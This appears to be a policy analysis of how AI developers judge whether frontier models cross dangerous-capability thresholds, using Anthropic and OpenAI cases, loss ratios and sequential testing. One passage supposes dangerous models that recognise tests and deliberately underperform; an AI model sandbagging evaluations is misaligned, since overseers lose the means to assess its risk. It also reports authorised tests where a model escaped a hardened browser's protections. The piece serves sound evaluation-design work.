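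| Mythos 5, novel weapons, June 2026 | Not crossed, but a much less clear judgement than before | Added safeguards against misuse and kept its existing protection against theft |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it (Anthropic). The developer therefore had to prove that a model was safe, as in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, was not near the threshold, so the policy still distinguished between models.

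The decision seems to reflect a high loss ratio, partly because a false alarm would have done little harm. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful content. They needed only moderate extra computing, and Anthropic could turn them off if the model proved to be below the threshold. The company also wanted practice with these protections before they were required, so using them unnecessarily would still have had some value. A less harmful false alarm raises L even for a developer that takes a modest view of the danger.

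OpenAI had taken early precautions before Astra. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, one step below Critical, it set out plans for stronger safeguards. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed that level 25 days later.

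OpenAI found that its August declaration was not a false alarm. If the company had waited for proof, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But one correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are correct, and OpenAI itself judged whether this one was correct.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 handles doubt in two ways. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats the model as having that ability. It is also uncertain about novel weapons, but concludes that the model falls short. It still thinks the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it added classifiers that block advanced biology research in the public version and began a programme to give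 vetted users access.

The burden of a false alarm may explain the difference, although Anthropic doesn't give this reason. The safeguards for known weapons were already running, so treating that threshold as crossed added little burden. For novel weapons, Anthropic's February policy recommends that the whole industry protect model weights roughly to SL4, a demanding security level defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic had not promised to meet that level by itself. In June it kept its existing security and acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising an attack. The new classifiers reduce misuse by customers, but they don't work if a thief runs the model on other computers.

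### Does one missing step settle the question?

A model crosses Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design, test and deploy a new weapon. A critic can argue that such thresholds favour a finding of "not crossed", because a developer can reach that finding by pointing to one step in the process that is missing or uncertain. To declare the threshold crossed, the developer needs evidence that covers nearly the whole process, which it can't ethically collect by having somebody build a weapon.

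The evidence on Mythos 5 was mixed in this way. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic describes this as its strongest single sign of the novel-weapons ability. If the two groups were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result is better evidence that the model helped generalists match specialists than that the generalists were superior. Anthropic weighed the result against the model's weakness at coming up with new ideas and recovering from critical errors.

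A simple calculation supports the critic. Suppose a weapon requires five difficult steps, a model can do all five, and the test for each step detects the ability 90% of the time. If the tests err independently and a developer requires a positive result on every step, it will declare the threshold crossed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To keep the chance of a missed danger at 5%, each test would have to detect the ability 99% of the time.

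If an attack requires an ability that neither the model nor its user has, the model isn't dangerous in that user's hands. But it's a mistake to conclude that the model lacks an ability just because testers failed to demonstrate it. An expert team can supply its own ideas, so Mythos 5's weakness at generating them offers less protection against such a team than against a beginner.

Testers can find that a model has crossed an end-state threshold. OpenAI's Critical level is also an end state, and OpenAI declared that Astra had reached it. Its testers could safely run the entire attack in a laboratory. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. A sceptic could have objected that a browser and an operating system are not the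 "many" critical systems the definition requires, but OpenAI did not treat this as decisive. The critic's argument is therefore strongest in biology, where testers can't carry out the last steps.

The wording of the standard can matter more than the evidence. In February, Anthropic's threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel weapons of extreme destructive power. The June system card applies a narrower test from version 3.3 of the policy, whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 3.3 to 26 May, two weeks before the card. In June, Anthropic found that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the February wording.

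One good reason to replace "significantly help" is that it is vague, but the replacement raises the standard, so a model can be more capable without being classed as dangerous. In September, Anthropic again placed a new model, Mythos 5.1, below the novel-weapons threshold "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on its public version.

If a company adds safeguards despite a finding of "not crossed", it prevents some of the harm that a missed danger would do. But those safeguards are voluntary, so the company can withdraw them more quietly than if it had declared the threshold crossed and had to explain their removal.

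### Warning levels below the red line

One proposed remedy keeps the end-state threshold as a red line and adds warning levels below it. The developer would tie these levels to measurements, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often a human has to correct it, and would commit to a response at each level before seeing the results. Evidence of partial progress would then trigger a response, and a developer who wanted to do nothing would have to justify that.

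Decision theory supports this design, because each safeguard causes its own loss if it proves unnecessary and so has its own loss ratio. Suppose a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000 units, which any one of these safeguards would prevent.

| Measure | Cost if unnecessary | L | Justified when the probability of danger reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests and a report to the board | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
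| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | 20 | 50 | 2% |
| Delay of the release | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Halt to development | 500 | 2 | 33% |

A developer with a single threshold has to choose one probability for all four measures. It will probably choose a high one, since crossing the threshold commits it to the most burdensome measures, and it will then apply the lighter ones too late. For simplicity, the example assumes that each measure works completely. If classifiers already prevent most of the harm, a delay prevents less and is justified only at a higher probability.

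Anthropic's February policy includes a version of this idea for models that could automate research. It says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may make sense.

Finding a suitable measurement is harder. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A warning level based on quick tests would flag every new model, and a warning based on laboratory trials would come too late.

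A warning level that flags every model can still be useful if the response adds little burden. The developer can then apply classifiers to every model without testing whether each one needs them, and focus its testing on whether more burdensome safeguards are needed. Warning levels for those safeguards need tests that are faster than a laboratory trial and harder than a quiz.

### When rivals do not wait

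A developer's loss ratio also depends on what its competitors do. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to those recommendations on its own.

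Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. If so, a false alarm does more harm, because the public loses the careful developer's influence, and a missed danger does less, because an attacker could turn to a rival's model anyway. Both changes lower the loss ratio L. Even pausing after a correct alarm prevents little harm if an equally dangerous model is on sale elsewhere.

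The argument depends on predicting a situation that Anthropic acknowledges has not yet arisen but considers likely enough to prepare for. A company is also a poor judge of how much the world benefits from its own lead. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count rivals' expected systems as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Every developer could then justify a low loss ratio by citing the others, and the public would face the combined risk of their decisions.

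The argument is much weaker for cheap safeguards. Anthropic says that it could apply its 2025 protections by itself at a reasonable cost, but that stronger ones, such as security against the most capable states, may be impossible without collective action. So a rival's behaviour is little reason for a developer to drop its classifiers, even if it is a reason not to halt development alone.

A shared rule would remove much of the problem. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic would like third parties to judge whether each developer's safety argument is good enough, and it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

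Existing law gives only partial guidance. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act also says that measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose models should be proportionate and take account of both severity and probability, which together determine the expected harm from a missed danger. The Act doesn't set a loss ratio, so two developers with the same duty could choose very different triggers. US aviation regulators are more specific, saying that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

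## Does a sensitive first test followed by a confirming one help?

A developer with a high loss ratio needs a low trigger, which flags many safe models. Breast screeners face the same problem. They recall about ten women after a mammogram for each one who has cancer, then use further tests to identify her. An AI developer can likewise run a quick, sensitive test on every model and a slower confirming test only on those it flags.

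### Two tests in a row

Suppose the screen catches 98% of dangerous models and flags 30% of safe ones, while the confirming test catches 90% and flags 5%. The developer applies full safeguards only if both tests flag the model. If the tests err independently, both will flag 0.98 × 0.90, or 88%, of dangerous models and 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%, of safe ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

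| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen clears | 0.4 | 686 | 0.06% |
| Screen flags, confirming test clears | 2.0 | 279 | 0.7% |
| Both flag | 17.6 | 14.7 | 55% |

Together, the two tests miss about 2.4 dangerous models, nearly all of which the screen flags and the confirming test clears. A model that the screen flagged and the confirming test cleared is still 12 times as likely to be dangerous as one that the screen cleared. A model that both tests flag is only slightly more likely than not to be dangerous, because so few models were dangerous to begin with.

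Whether the confirming test reduces harm depends on the loss ratio. This table compares several rules for the same 1,000 models, with a loss of 1 for each false alarm and L for each missed danger.

| Apply full safeguards if | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total loss, L = 50 | Total loss, L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen flags the model | 0.4 | 294 | 314 | 374 |
| The confirming test, run on every model, flags it | 2.0 | 49 | 149 | 449 |
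| Both tests flag it | 2.4 | 15 | 133 | 487 |
| Either test flags it | 0.04 | 328 | 330 | 336 |
| Both flag it, with a lower trigger on the confirming test | 0.8 | 56 | 96 | 215 |

Requiring two alarms at the original triggers does less harm than the other three rules at L = 50 but more than any of them at L = 200. The rule in the last row does less harm than all four at both ratios. It lowers the confirming trigger until that test also catches 98% of dangerous models, which raises its false alarm rate from 5% to 19% if scores follow bell curves. This adds fairly few false alarms because the screen has already removed 70% of the safe models. A developer who sets the confirming trigger high because the screen is already cautious will clear some of the dangerous models that the screen caught.

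Licensing exams can mislead a developer here too. A board that requires candidates to pass both a written and a practical exam is strict, since a weak candidate has to be lucky twice. Requiring two alarms before acting is lenient, since a dangerous model goes without safeguards if either test misses it. To match the board's rule, a developer would require the model to clear both tests and apply safeguards if either one flags it.

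Testers often treat the highest level of danger that any test implies as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is, according to *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such testing. A further test can then raise the estimate but never lower it. A confirming test, by contrast, can overrule an earlier one, so it has to be good at finding the ability as well as at avoiding false alarms.

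### Tests with the same blind spots

The 88% figure is calculated as if the two tests' errors were independent. If the tests tend to miss the same dangerous models, the pair catches slightly more of them, up to 90% if the confirming test would also miss every one that the screen misses. Shared false alarms have a larger, harmful effect. If the screen also flags every safe model that the confirming test would flag, the pair raises 49 false alarms instead of 15, and the screen's only benefit is that the developer runs the confirming test on 686 fewer models.

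These figures hold the tests' hit rates fixed at 98% and 90%. The more serious possibility is that a weakness shared by both tests makes these rates too high. A developer would probably measure them on reference models that try their best. Suppose that 5 of the 20 dangerous models recognise tests and deliberately underperform on both. The pair then misses those 5 and 1.8 of the other 15, or 6.8 of the 20. Lowering the trigger score on either test helps little if these models score close to zero.

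OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers two responses to this kind of underperformance. Testers can prevent it by finding a better way to draw out the model's ability, or they can use a cautious upper bound on what the model would score if it tried. A developer who suspects underperformance but can't prevent it can only use the upper bound, and a second test of the same kind can't replace that bound.

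### Safeguards during the second test

A confirming test takes time, and someone has to decide whether to apply safeguards in the meantime. If the developer waits for confirmation, 19.6 of the 20 dangerous models run without safeguards during the test. If the developer applies safeguards as soon as the first test flags a model, they also cover 294 safe models, though only briefly for most. Suppose confirmation takes 25 days and a model stays in use for a year. The safe models then spend a total of about 34 model-years under unnecessary safeguards, compared with 294 if safeguards depended on the first test alone.

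Early safeguards therefore remove the danger of waiting for the confirming test, with only a modest downside. They don't help with the two dangerous models that the confirming test clears, because the safeguards are lifted on the day of the result. Only a stricter cutoff for clearing models reduces the number of dangerous models cleared.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, describes this arrangement as an option in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It says some developers may put in place safeguards that would be sufficient whatever the tests find, and continue detailed assessment during a limited release.

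### Tests that stop when they have enough evidence

Two fixed tests in a row are a simple case of sequential testing, in which the tester checks the results along the way and decides whether to pass, fail or keep testing. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, discussed earlier for AI models, began as a way to check the quality of light bulbs. Vos (2000), in *A Bayesian Procedure in the Context of Sequential Mastery Testing*, credits Ferguson with bringing it to education in 1969. Ferguson showed that it could halve the average length of a test without making decisions less accurate.

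The examiner names two levels, for instance a non-master who answers 50% of questions correctly and a master who answers 70%. Each right answer multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of mastery by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If α is the acceptable chance of a false pass and β of a false fail, the examiner uses these limits:

pass when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α; fail when it drops to β/(1 − α)

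With the risks of a false pass and a false fail both at 10%, the limits are 9 and 1/9, so seven right answers in a row pass a student and five wrong ones in a row fail one. If the examiner cuts the risk of a false pass to 2%, a pass takes 12 right answers in a row, while a fail still takes five wrong ones. A cautious AI tester instead needs a longer run of wrong answers before deciding that a model lacks the capability.

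The probability ratio test doesn't account for the cost of testing. Lewis and Sheehan included it in a Bayesian version in 1990, and Vos built a simpler one for questions of equal difficulty. In Vos's version, each question has a cost, each wrong decision has a loss, and the examiner compares the expected losses from passing, failing and asking another question. When no questions are left, the examiner uses the Bayes rule for a fixed-length exam. The examiner then works backwards to the first question, assuming at each point that every later choice will be the best one.

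Take a test of at most ten questions with a standard of 60% correct, where each wrong decision does as much harm as asking 100 questions. Before the test, every level of ability is equally likely. A student with six right out of nine has a 38% chance of being below the standard, so passing this student now has an expected loss of 38.2. After a tenth question, the examiner would pass the student if the answer was right and fail the student if it was wrong. The expected loss would then be 36.8, including 1 for the question, so the examiner should ask it. If a wrong decision did only as much harm as asking 40 questions, stopping would be better.

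A student with eight right out of nine should pass without a tenth question, because even a wrong answer would leave the probability of non-mastery at 12%. Doctors use the same reasoning when they skip a test whose result could not change the treatment.

Vos compared three procedures on 1,000 simulated students, counting an error of either kind as a loss of 100 questions. Accuracy here is phi, the correlation between students' true and assigned categories, which is 1 if every decision is right and about 0 if decisions are random.

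| Maximum length | Fixed test: questions, phi | Probability ratio test: average questions, phi | Bayesian rule: average questions, phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 0.652 | 8.6, 0.584 | 5.8, 0.610 |
| 25 | 25, 0.787 | 14.5, 0.723 | 9.5, 0.620 |
| 50 | 50, 0.718 | 17.4, 0.718 | 11.2, 0.692 |

The Bayesian rule asked far fewer questions and was usually somewhat less accurate. Vos estimates by interpolation that the other two would need more questions to match its accuracy, and so calls it the most efficient of the three. The advantage is clear in some comparisons but absent in others. With a maximum of 25 questions, for example, the Bayesian rule averaged 9.5 questions and scored 0.620 for accuracy, while an ordinary ten-question test scored 0.652.

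The simulated tests also held students to a higher standard than the one Vos used to check the decisions. Vos treated an ability of 0 as equivalent to 60% correct answers, but in the Rasch model that generated the answers, a student of ability 0 gets only 50% of questions of difficulty 0 right. Even a test without measurement error would have wrongly failed about 16% of the students, with a phi of about 0.72, almost exactly what two of the three procedures reached at 50 questions. The savings in questions are plausible, but the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a test would perform if both standards matched.

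Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test for AI models saves up to 40% of runs, but that figure is an average for models that truly lack the ability. In the earlier example, the harmless model needed about 48 runs. A model that succeeds on 5% of runs would need more than 60 on average, because its results keep moving the ratio in both directions. Borderline models take the longest, so a developer can't count on the saving when planning a release.

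The cost of a single run should rarely be a reason to stop testing for dangerous abilities. An attempt at a simulated network costs a few hundred dollars at most, and a missed danger could cost billions, so Vos's rule would continue testing until further runs were very unlikely to change the decision. The rule is more useful for choosing between kinds of test. The Frontier Model Forum describes trials that simulate a whole attack, with and without a model's help, as extremely resource-intensive and perhaps not feasible for every model. Such trials are best reserved for models that less demanding tests can't clear.

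### Training compute as the first filter

The cheapest way to screen AI models requires no test and uses training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which developers can forecast before training starts. Koessler and colleagues recommend it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some early precautions. They advise against using it to decide whether a model is safe, because compute is only a rough guide to ability, and ability is an imperfect guide to risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and then requires the developer to evaluate it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

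Dangerous models that a filter wrongly exempts never reach the later tests, so improving those tests can't catch them. If a compute filter exempted one dangerous model in ten from the two tests above, the chain would catch 79% of dangerous models instead of 88%. The filter can miss a small model trained mostly on biological sequences, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to make an exception for such specialised models.

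A compute threshold can also miss gains that take little training. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those under the EU AI Act, relies on the legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not.

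### Quick tests and deep dives

Quick automated tests follow the compute filter. The Frontier Model Forum describes "leading indicators" that developers can track during training, such as standard test scores or how well a model predicts the next word of a scientific text. A sudden jump calls for fuller testing, and if that confirms a dangerous ability, the developer may tighten security for the rest of the training run. An unexpectedly low score may also justify a closer look, because the test could be faulty or the model could be underperforming deliberately.

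For models that need further assessment, the Forum outlines three assessments in sequence. A relative assessment, which takes days, compares the new model with one the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, tests whether the model supplies a skill that attackers lack. A threat simulation has people or the model attempt a large part of an attack. The Forum describes the order as a conceptual guide and says developers often run the assessments in parallel.

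The Forum says developers may err towards sending too many models on to further assessment, because a miss does more harm than an unnecessary test. That is the right way for the trigger to err, but the Forum doesn't set an error rate for any stage. If each of the three assessments wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous models that reach it, and a single clearance ends the process, the three together miss 14% of the dangerous models. To keep the total miss rate to 5%, each stage could wrongly clear no more than 1.7%.

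Repeated relative assessments can also miss gains that add up across models. If a three-point gain never prompts a fuller study, then after five models, each three points better than the last, the newest is 15 points above the last one that anybody studied closely. According to the Forum, many developers guard against this by fixing in advance a rise in score or a length of time that triggers a more thorough assessment. Each new model should be compared with the last one that had a thorough assessment.

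OpenAI's framework combines "scalable" automated evaluations with periodic "deep dives". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, describes the automated evaluations as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent. The framework uses the deep dives to validate the automated evaluations, which is different from confirming an alarm. If a developer runs deep dives only on models that the automated evaluations flag, it will learn how many alarms were false but not how many dangerous models the evaluations missed.

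To find misses, the developer has to run deep dives on some cleared models too. In the example, the screen clears 686 models and 0.4 of them are dangerous, so a developer would have to study about 1,700 cleared models to expect a dangerous one among them, which is more models than any company has. A reference model that has the dangerous ability is a more practical check on the quick tests, because the developer already knows the right answer.

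### The Astra alarm

OpenAI's Astra model is a clear case of an early alarm that later testing confirmed. The alarm of 7 August 2026, that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, rested on a few days of internal tests, which OpenAI called preliminary, and on some expert assessments. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. While the alarm was unconfirmed, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

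The second stage had to check for a false alarm. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the material before. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Before OpenAI confirmed the alarm on 1 September, experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, which led to the successful attacks described earlier.

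The confirmation was much stronger than a second run of ExploitBench would have been, because the new flaws removed a source of error that a rerun would have kept, and the expert work was a different kind of test. However, OpenAI ran or organised all the stages and judged the results itself.

Neither announcement states what result would have cleared Astra. If OpenAI had thought Astra 50% likely to be Critical after the first alarm, a positive result on the example's confirming test, which catches 90% of Critical models and flags 5% of others, would have raised that to 95%. A negative result would have lowered it only to about 10%. At a loss ratio of 50, a developer should keep the safeguards on when the probability is above 2%, so a negative result could not have overturned the alarm. With the lower trigger, which catches 98% of Critical models, a negative result would have lowered the probability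 to about 2.4%, still slightly above that threshold.

OpenAI's procedures have changed since then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

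Under this arrangement, some protections apply before any capability test indicates danger, so a dangerous model that the screen misses is still partly protected against during research. Models must then pass reviews before wider access, and a mistaken clearance at that stage exposes many more people than a mistake during research. Each review should therefore require stronger evidence than the one before.
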